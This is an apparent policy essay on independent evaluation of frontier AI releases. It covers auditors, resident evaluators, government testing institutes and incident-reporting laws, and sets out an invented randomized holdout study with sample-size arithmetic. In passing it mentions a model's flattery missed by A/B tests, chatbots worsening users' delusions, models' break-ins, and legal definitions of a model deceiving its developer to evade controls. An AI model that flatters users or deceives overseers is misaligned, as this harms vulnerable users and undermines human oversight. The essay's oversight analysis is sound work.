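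AI developers have even more freedom, because no regulator holds a comparable list of the experiments they run on their users. They also tend to report less. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model with 183 sources published after release, 152 of them entirely from third parties. It looked for seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' coverage was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance across groups more broadly and more rigorously.

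The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of third-party evaluations. Reuel and colleagues found them by searching for papers on each topic, so a paper in the sample on bias was chosen because it covered bias. A developer's release report has to cover everything from coding ability to safety, so it will naturally say less about any one subject. The decline over time is harder to explain this way, since it compares developers with earlier developers.

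Outsiders also can't replace developers completely. According to Reuel and colleagues, only developers can report authoritatively on where the training data came from, how much training cost and who moderated the content. The developers they interviewed gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. This suggests a legal requirement would increase reporting, although it wouldn't make the reports more candid.

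Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in jobs or trust, so their findings cover only who tests models. Records of who measures consequences are probably even sparser. A company can evaluate itself frankly, as Anthropic did when it replaced its first explanation of its models' break-ins with a more worrying one, but Anthropic decided for itself whether to look again.

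### Officials who did not write the rule

Regulators have a similar conflict of interest when they review their own rules. In *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy*, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, lists agencies' lack of impartiality among the main obstacles to useful reviews.

Aldy proposes that agencies consider making officials who neither wrote the rule nor enforce it mainly responsible for reviewing it. The people who wrote a rule have an interest in defending their forecast of its effects. Those who enforce it may have built their careers on it, and they deal mostly with firms that break it, so they are poorly placed to judge whether it does any good. Officials elsewhere in the agency would have neither problem, and they could still use the agency's data and ask colleagues what the rule was for.

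The experience of NHTSA, the car safety agency, offers some support for this. Its permanent evaluation staff found that the third brake light worked far less well than the agency had forecast, and the agency published the finding. But a separate office still answers to the same agency head, who can cut its budget or withhold its reports. Aldy also recommends giving outsiders the data so that they can repeat the analysis. That would be an easy way to check a separate office's work, at least where the data contain no business secrets or personal records.

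A separate office may still end up reviewing one rule at a time. Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, distinguish three goals of a review: finding out whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning lessons for other rules and agencies. They examined the presidential orders and major laws on retrospective review and found that the US government had almost always asked the issuing agency to look at a single rule, with a focus on relevance and cost. In their view, this arrangement is only good for making that one rule cheaper. They recommend new guidance and new institutions to help agencies learn from each other's rules.

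Some lessons appear only when someone compares many cases. No review of a single rule could have revealed that regulators overestimate costs more often than they underestimate them. Similarly, a review of GPT-4o can establish that OpenAI's A/B tests missed the model's flattery, but finding out how often such tests miss a harm requires comparing many releases by several companies. Rival companies are unlikely to pool that information voluntarily. Fraas (2025), in *Administrative Initiatives to Advance Retrospective Analysis*, likewise values looking back partly because it can improve forecasts for future rules.

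A body that studies many rules will know each one less well than the agency that wrote it. Agencies also measure different things, which makes their results hard to combine. Neither problem seems insurmountable, since Morgenstern compared forecasts with outcomes for rules as different as those on egg safety and appliance efficiency.

Audit offices already work across agencies. The auditors in Washington and Luxembourg could compare dozens of reviews because no single department employed them. However, they mostly checked whether agencies had evaluated their rules and did not estimate the rules' effects. New York's law on hiring tools provides an unusually direct test of independence, because the state's auditors and the city's enforcement department examined the same companies, and the auditors found far more potential violations. The auditors may have found more simply because they searched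 more thoroughly, which the department had less reason to do.

Legislatures have the strongest powers of any possible evaluator, since they can question ministers under oath and then change the law. But they tend to wait for a scandal, as the Dutch parliament did, and a governing party has little wish to investigate its own ministers. Legislatures are therefore better suited to ordering evaluations and acting on the findings than to doing the evaluations themselves.

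### The accident board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents but has no regulatory power. Its investigators collect wreckage, recordings and testimony, and can subpoena records. They invite the manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, to contribute technical staff, because those organizations know the equipment best. The board alone determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to adopt them. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate.

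Because the NTSB is separate from the FAA, it can blame the regulator for an accident. In January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB attributed the accident to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes, and to its failure to review data and act on earlier recommendations. FAA investigators might have reached the same conclusion, but they would have had to blame their own employer.

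The board can't make the FAA follow its recommendations. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA and in September 2026 judged 11 of the responses "unacceptable". The FAA had not agreed, for example, to require ADS-B In, which receives the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. According to the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, the system could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

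The FAA had acted on some of the board's concerns. It had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart. Its administrator said the agency could act on ADS-B In without Congress but would prefer instructions from lawmakers. The board labels a response "unacceptable" when an agency disagrees, when it offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or when it acts too slowly. Some of the 11 unacceptable responses may therefore not have been refusals, and the FAA may not have done everything it promised in the other 22.

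Congress had not settled the matter either, and twenty months after the crash the board's request was still unmet. The Senate passed one bill unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The House passed a rival bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

Letting the board issue orders would be the wrong way to fix this. The board would then have to weigh costs and defend its decisions, and after the next crash it might have to investigate its own rule. Its public ratings are a reasonable compromise because they show lawmakers and the press which recommendations the regulator has not satisfied.

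An accident board for AI, like those that investigate plane crashes, would suit events such as the attack on Hugging Face if it could compel companies to preserve and hand over logs. The outside researchers who investigated that attack had no such power and worked within dates that OpenAI had set. A board would be much less useful for harms that develop slowly, because no single event would prompt it to investigate whether, for example, chatbots have made thousands of people lonelier.

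### Auditors whom the company pays

Several proposals for frontier AI rely on private auditors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which checks a system's results, usually after deployment, from assurance, a term borrowed from accounting, which also examines how people build and run the system and continues throughout its life. Kim and colleagues prefer outside evaluators to avoid conflicts of interest, though they accept that outsiders may lack critical data. They also note that training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage.

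Kim and colleagues tried their method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method was usable and could identify problems. They did not test whether organizations that follow good procedures cause less harm. They also define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify.

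How auditors get their work and pay matters more than what they call themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is also harder than measuring smoke, and an AI auditor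 therefore has more room to be lenient.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 contains only some of these protections. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. They would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its models. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

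Requiring that an evaluator's fee not depend on its findings addresses the crudest form of bribery, but does little about the evaluator's incentive to please the company so that it is hired again. If a company pays an evaluator $2 million a year and can choose another one next year, a harsh report may cost the evaluator every future fee. Assigning evaluators at random, or letting a public body choose them, would remove most of this pressure.

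A bill before the Massachusetts senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The evaluators would still have a financial reason to please the developers that hire them. More frequent assessments would catch changes in a model sooner, but they would also strengthen that incentive by making each client worth more to its evaluator.

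### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of frontier development generally.

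Six people from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, already have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company's criteria for evaluators include expertise in frontier models and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

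METR's funding avoids the repeat-business problem. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Critics still see potential conflicts of interest, point to the failings of the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation.

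Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom supervisors place inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, so it may worry about losing its access even though it receives no fee.

Control over publication is the other weak point. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, though METR could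 still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster.

The same assessment contains the best evidence so far that METR can publish findings that are unwelcome to the company it evaluates. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the assessment found Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. However, the redactions prevent readers from checking the finding properly.

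Access alone also doesn't make a good evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Solaiman is well informed but has a stake in the issue, because Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic.

Other companies have promised less. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves.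 By mid-October, OpenAI had announced no plan to bring in evaluators.

### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public has never seen, The Next Web reports. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards so that its staff can test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models, with the aim of understanding security risks before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

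CAISI is much less independent of politicians than of companies. According to The Next Web, the Trump administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House forced him out after four days. The administration had earlier renamed the institute and moved its focus from safety research to standards and national security. CAISI would struggle to run a ten-year study if its purpose changed with each president.

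The institutes also have little power, because a company can avoid an evaluator it finds inconvenient when testing is voluntary. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government could review frontier models.

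A framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would make CAISI's testing mandatory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Testing by an understaffed agency would therefore be a formality. The framework also assumes that a new industry of private assessors will develop, but *Democratic Governance* argues that with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

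### Capture, cost and secrecy

Critics accuse Anthropic of serving its own interests in two incompatible ways. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the company asked for too little. Hashim considers the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argues that the draft could make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

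Amodei replies to the charge of capture that Anthropic accepted evaluators before any law required them. That shows the company was willing to bear the cost, but a rich company could do so and still benefit if poorer rivals had to follow. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered the other charge by saying that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would settle for. Mowshowitz's argument seems better, since lawmakers rarely add requirements that even the bill's sponsors left out.

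The cost of evaluators looks modest for frontier companies. If five of them each had as many resident evaluators as METR has at Anthropic, there would be 30 evaluators in total, and assessing each company every four months would mean 15 assessments a year. Anthropic alone plans to list its shares at a valuation of over $2 trillion. Finding people who understand frontier models and don't already work for their developers may be harder than paying them. The cost would matter more if lawmakers applied the same duties to small firms.

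Secrecy is a more serious objection, and it applies to governments as well as companies. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary model reviews by August (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The White House then declined to publish it (Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn which companies were covered, what the criteria were or how officials had reached their results, so independent scholars could not check any of it. Organizations on the left and the right signed a joint letter asking for the framework's release.

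There is good reason to keep some of this material private, because a published test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic makes a similar case for its own redactions. That reasoning justifies withholding the test questions and some of the answers, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which companies take part.

### Who would look at the consequences

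Most of these proposals concern what a model might do, and several end when the company releases it.

| Arrangement | Who evaluates | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government testing agreements | CAISI | Security risks before release |
| OpenAI's June 2026 framework | CAISI and private assessors | Testing before release |
| Massachusetts bill | Evaluators whom developers hire | Catastrophic risks, every four months |
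| Leaked Anthropic bill | Registered evaluators | Catastrophic risks from release or use |
| METR at Anthropic | Non-profit staff inside the company | Models, incidents and safety practices, before and after release |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers, auditors and resident evaluators | Risks during development and at release |

Anthropic's own policy framework goes a little further. Anthropic (2026) would have developers disclose risks and incidents on an ongoing basis, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. Incident reports cover events after release, but they do not replace a study of a model's effects.

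The leaked bill shows how narrow the focus is. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that drove 100 users to suicide would not meet the test. Anthropic would presumably reply that its framework leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states, which could set their own rules. Even if they did, someone would still have to find out what the chatbot had done.

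The people best at testing frontier models may not be the right people to evaluate the consequences of deploying them. Finding out whether a chatbot makes people ill requires epidemiologists and hospital records, and studying its effect on young programmers requires economists and payroll data. Academics have this expertise and are usually independent, but they lack the companies' usage records and cannot make anyone respond to their findings. A public audit office or a new body with legal access to those records could commission the studies, choose the researchers and pay them. It would not need to regulate anyone, and, like the NTSB, it could publish a rating of each response to its recommendations.

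## What a credible assessment of a frontier AI release would require

A public body with legal access to company records could plan its assessment of a new chatbot version months before the release. In this invented example, a company with 60 million adult users will replace version A of its chatbot with version B on March 1. The public body has hired epidemiologists and economists to find out how the change affects users' mental health and work.

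The team will estimate the effect of version B relative to version A, because the company is choosing between them. The result won't show whether people would be better off without any chatbot, because both groups have one.

### Decisions before the release

In January the team publicly registers its main outcome, hypothesis and method of analysis. The main outcome is the share of users who have an emergency visit or hospital admission for psychosis, mania or self-harm in the six months after March 1. The hypothesis is that version B changes this share. The team also registers secondary outcomes, such as earnings and a possible benefit, the number of users who start treatment with a doctor.

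Registration prevents the team from searching through many outcomes and reporting whichever one looks alarming. If the team tested five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and version B affected none of them, it would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The team can explore other outcomes later, as long as it presents the findings as hypotheses for the next study. A public register also reveals studies that are never published, as the US drug regulator's records did for the unpublished antidepressant trials.

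The company also registers a commitment to withdraw version B if the results reach a stated threshold. It can set that threshold more honestly in January than after a popular launch.

The company then records when each country and type of subscription gets version B, including any delays and reversals. The team needs these dates to study effects on people who don't use the chatbot, which a comparison between users would miss. If the company can stagger the launch, it randomizes the order of countries.

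Within each country, the company keeps a random group of users on version A for six months as a holdout. It assigns people rather than accounts where it can, since someone with one account at home and another at work might otherwise get both versions. It also freezes version A, except that if a safety filter needs an urgent change, both groups get it on the same day.

For five years the company keeps both models, their standing instructions and settings, and a log of which version produced each answer. The log is necessary because companies sometimes reroute conversations from one model to another. Investigators can use the preserved models to rerun the conversations that preceded a crisis.

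### Counting users and linking records

The company reports the number of users, conversations and hours of use each month, by version, country and age group. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request similar figures, along with breakdowns by industry and by purpose, such as therapy or CV screening. The public body can divide the number of incident reports by these usage figures to compare rates across versions and countries.

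The denominator for the main comparison is everyone the company assigned to a version, including people who stopped using the chatbot. If version B upset vulnerable users so much that many left in the first week, counting only active users would make it look safer than it is.

The company doesn't know who went to hospital, so the team has to link its records to health records. It can do this without putting names, conversations and diagnoses in one place:

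1. The company gives a separate linkage office each participant's name, date of birth and a random code.
2. The linkage office finds the matching patients and tells the health authority which code belongs to whom.
3. The company and the health authority each send their data to a secure computer system under the codes. The company sends the version and hours of use, and the health authority sends the dates of any psychiatric emergencies.
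4. The team analyses the data inside that system and takes out only summary tables, after staff have checked that nobody is identifiable.

The tax authority could supply earnings and employment in the same way.

Many people open a chatbot account with little more than an email address, so the team will probably have to ask for identifying details and for consent to the linkage. It should ask before the company assigns anyone to a version, so that the two groups stay comparable. Otherwise the version could influence who agrees, for example if a flattering chatbot makes its users more trusting. Volunteers may still be healthier than other users, so the result may not apply to everyone.

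The contract gives the team the right to publish whatever it finds. The company gets 30 days to identify trade secrets in categories agreed beforehand, and the team states where it has removed anything. The company can't delay publication or see the results early enough to change the study.

Linked records can show that version B causes harm without showing why. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose having large panels of remote participants use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they relied on them, adapted them or gave up on them. The panels might reveal the reason for the harm, for instance that people stop checking version B's answers. But to protect participants, the panels would use stand-in tasks for high-stakes risks, so they can't replace a count of real emergencies.

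### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose 0.10% of users have a psychiatric emergency within six months on version A, and the team wants to detect a rise to 0.12%. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0010 and p₂ is 0.0012. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally safe. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This chance is the study's power. The result is

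n = 7.85 × 0.0021976 / 0.00000004 ≈ 431,000

With groups of this size, the team expects about 431 emergencies on version A and 517 on version B, a difference of 86. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 31 in either direction (√(431 + 517)). The expected difference is about 2.8 times this variation, which is just large enough because the required multiple is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. Raising the power to 90% would require about 577,000 people per group.

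Suppose 0.10% of people have an emergency on version A and 0.12% on version B. Among 60 million users, that difference would mean 12,000 additional emergencies. In a study with 1,000 people in each group, though, the expected number of emergencies would be 1.0 on version A and 1.2 on version B, and there would be a 30% chance (e^−1.2) that nobody in the version B group had one. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, version B would have to raise the rate roughly tenfold, to about 1%.

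The company doesn't need equal groups, because almost everyone gets version B anyway. If the team can follow 10 million of those users, a holdout of about 201,000 is enough. Other practical problems increase the number:

| Complication | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 431,000 |
| Five main outcomes, each tested at the 1% level | 642,000 |
| A fifth of the holdout uses version B through another account | 686,000 |
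| Health records capture only half of the emergencies | 863,000 |
| Only 30% of users agree to have their records linked | 1.44 million invited |

These complications can occur together, so a realistic study might have to invite several million people. Denmark has excellent registers but only about six million people, so even the simplest version, with 862,000 participants, would need about one Dane in seven. The team would have to combine participants from several countries.

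A study of this size is informative even if it finds no clear difference. Suppose the team counts 431 emergencies on version A and 440 on version B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.011 percentage points to a rise of 0.016. The team could rule out the rise of 0.02 points it set out to detect, but it couldn't call version B harmless. If it counted 517 on version B, the interval would run from a rise of 0.006 points to a rise of 0.034, or roughly 3,600 to 20,400 additional emergencies among all users.

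### When withholding a version is ethical

Medical researchers use the term "equipoise" for real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Under equipoise, a holdout is easy to defend because the people in it keep the chatbot they had the day before, and nobody knows whether they are missing a benefit or avoiding a harm. Launching version B for everyone at once would also be an experiment, but it would expose more people and provide no way to learn the result.

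The holdout becomes unethical if the company has good evidence that version A is dangerous and version B fixes the problem. For example, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, it would have been hard to justify leaving several hundred thousand randomly chosen people on the old model for six months, even though many users wanted to keep it. OpenAI could instead have switched users quickly in random order, but it would have learned only about short-term effects.

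If the company suspects version B, it should reverse the proportions, giving version B to 431,000 people and leaving everyone else on version A. At the rates in the example, this would cause about 86 additional emergencies before the team had its answer, compared with about 11,900 if everyone but the holdout got version B. If the suspicion is strong, even 86 is too many, and the company shouldn't release version B to anyone until it has dealt with the problem.

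Mixed cases are harder. Version B might give much better medical advice to most users but make delusions worse in a few. A short holdout still seems acceptable because nobody knows the net effect, but the team should exclude people for whom one version is clearly worse. If version B added a link to a crisis hotline, for example, the company could add the link to version A too.

Users should know that the company is comparing versions and be able to leave the study. Companies already assign people to different versions without asking, so a clear notice may be enough for the assignment, but linking someone's health records calls for individual consent. An independent committee should review the results every month and be able to stop the study. It needs a stricter threshold for early results than for the final one, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

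### What the law already supplies

European and American laws provide some of the information this assessment would need. Most of these laws produce reports of single events, which evaluators can use to spot a problem but not to determine how often it occurs or how many people would have been harmed without the release.

| Legal duty | Status in December 2026 | Does it yield data for estimating effects? |
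|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72: monitoring of high-risk systems | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, since it covers performance but requires no control group |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents | As above | No, only reports of events |
| EU AI Act, Article 112: evaluation of the Act | First full report due in August 2029 | Only if someone collects the data first |
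| Digital Services Act, Article 40: researcher access | In force, and applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 | Yes, if the company has suitable data |
| California's SB 53: critical safety incidents | In force | No, only reports of events |
| New York's RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No, only reports of events |

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, to check that they still comply with the Act. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might therefore track its error rates without finding out whether it helped employers hire better or more fairly. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk under the Act, because the category depends on specific uses such as hiring.

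In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also gave the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable to products since August 2026. But the provisions that define which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so probably neither article binds anyone in practice. Systems already on the market by the new dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

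Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The duty to report begins when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In a psychiatric crisis, that link is often unknown. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but those reports also describe individual events.

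The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, now supervises most systems in which one company makes both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The omnibus lets it order such a company to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance, which could preserve old models and logs for evaluators. However, the office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it probably couldn't pass the records to a team studying hospital admissions.

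Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the Act. The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but left this article unchanged, including the August 2029 deadline for the first full report. If the rules for listed uses had started in August 2026 as planned, the Commission would have had the three years of data that its own guidance recommends. It will now have 20 months of data for those uses and 12 for AI in products, less the time it needs to write the report.

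### Researcher access in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, comes closest to what the team needs. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large services to study systemic risks, including risks to mental health. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data they can request, including A/B test results, records of what individual users saw, and records of changes to moderation systems. Commercial reasons don't automatically entitle a company to refuse, though the regulator may require extra security, such as analysis inside a protected computer system. The regulation also requires companies to supply documentation and generally not to restrict the researchers' analytical tools, partly so that researchers can combine the data with other sources.

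ChatGPT came under these rules on August 31, 2026, when the Commission classified it as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether researchers can also request data on ordinary chats. A study of delusions would need that data, because people develop delusions in long personal conversations rather than in web searches. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

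Researchers have found the procedure difficult. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025 and was rejected in February. The application failed five of seven conditions. The team couldn't prove that its members were university researchers because it had submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

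The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026. All were still under assessment or had been decided without any release of data. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access.

Even a successful request covers only data that exist. A company can answer that it never ran a holdout or no longer has the old logs, and Article 40 doesn't oblige it to create the missing data. Researchers would have much more evidence if the law also required the largest services to record their release dates, keep old versions and withhold each major change from a small group of users.

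### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The definition does not cover a gradual rise in psychiatric emergencies.

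New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description, and must state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. The required information doesn't include how many people were using the model or how often similar situations ended safely, so the state won't be able to calculate an incident rate.

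Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended law gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority. The department could conceivably ask developers for usage figures as well. Its reports would then serve as a rough warning system, but they would still lack a control group.

### Models that change before the study ends

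The most practical objection to a six-month study is that the company may have replaced version B by the time it ends, so the result would describe a product nobody uses. If emergencies accumulate evenly over time, a one-month study of the same groups would record only a sixth as many, so the team would need about 2.6 million people per group instead of 431,000. The shorter study would also miss any harm that takes longer than a month to develop.

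The team can instead evaluate a series of updates. The company gives a random group of users each update six months after everyone else. Comparing this group with other users estimates the effect of getting new versions earlier. The comparison can't attribute a harm to one particular update, but it can show whether the company's updates are, on the whole, making users better or worse off. If users are worse off, the preserved versions and logs help narrow down which update is responsible.

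Old results also remain useful because companies reuse training methods. If a study found that training on users' ratings had put vulnerable people in hospital, the finding would matter to every developer that trains on such ratings, even after the model was retired. And the team can follow people's health for years after the holdout ends, because both versions need to run only during the exposure period.

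If a company replaces its model every few weeks and the harm takes a year to appear, evaluators will not be able to tell which version caused it and can only study the product as a whole.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

An estimate of harm doesn't require publishing figures on use by industry or region. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep those figures secret because, as Stein and colleagues warn, they could show competitors where to find customers. The information the estimate does require wouldn't help a rival build a better model. The team needs to know which version each participant had, and readers need the size of the groups, the number of emergencies and the method.

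Privacy is a harder problem, because strong safeguards also make results harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that researchers who obtain sensitive data under Article 40 won't be able to share them outside their team. Some results may not suit ordinary academic publication, although *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, requires applicants to commit to publishing their results free of charge. In the invented study, a second team could enter the same secure system and repeat the analysis from the registered plan. Readers would still have to take some of the work on trust, but they would no longer depend on a single group hired to do the study.

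A holdout costs a large company relatively little. Only 431,000 of 60 million users (0.7%) stay on version A, and the company already has the model and the machines to run it. Most of the money goes to recruiting participants, linking records and paying the team. If each psychiatric emergency cost $10,000 to treat, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 12,000 additional emergencies in the example would cost $120 million every six months. A study costing tens of millions of dollars could therefore pay for itself if it led the company to fix the problem.

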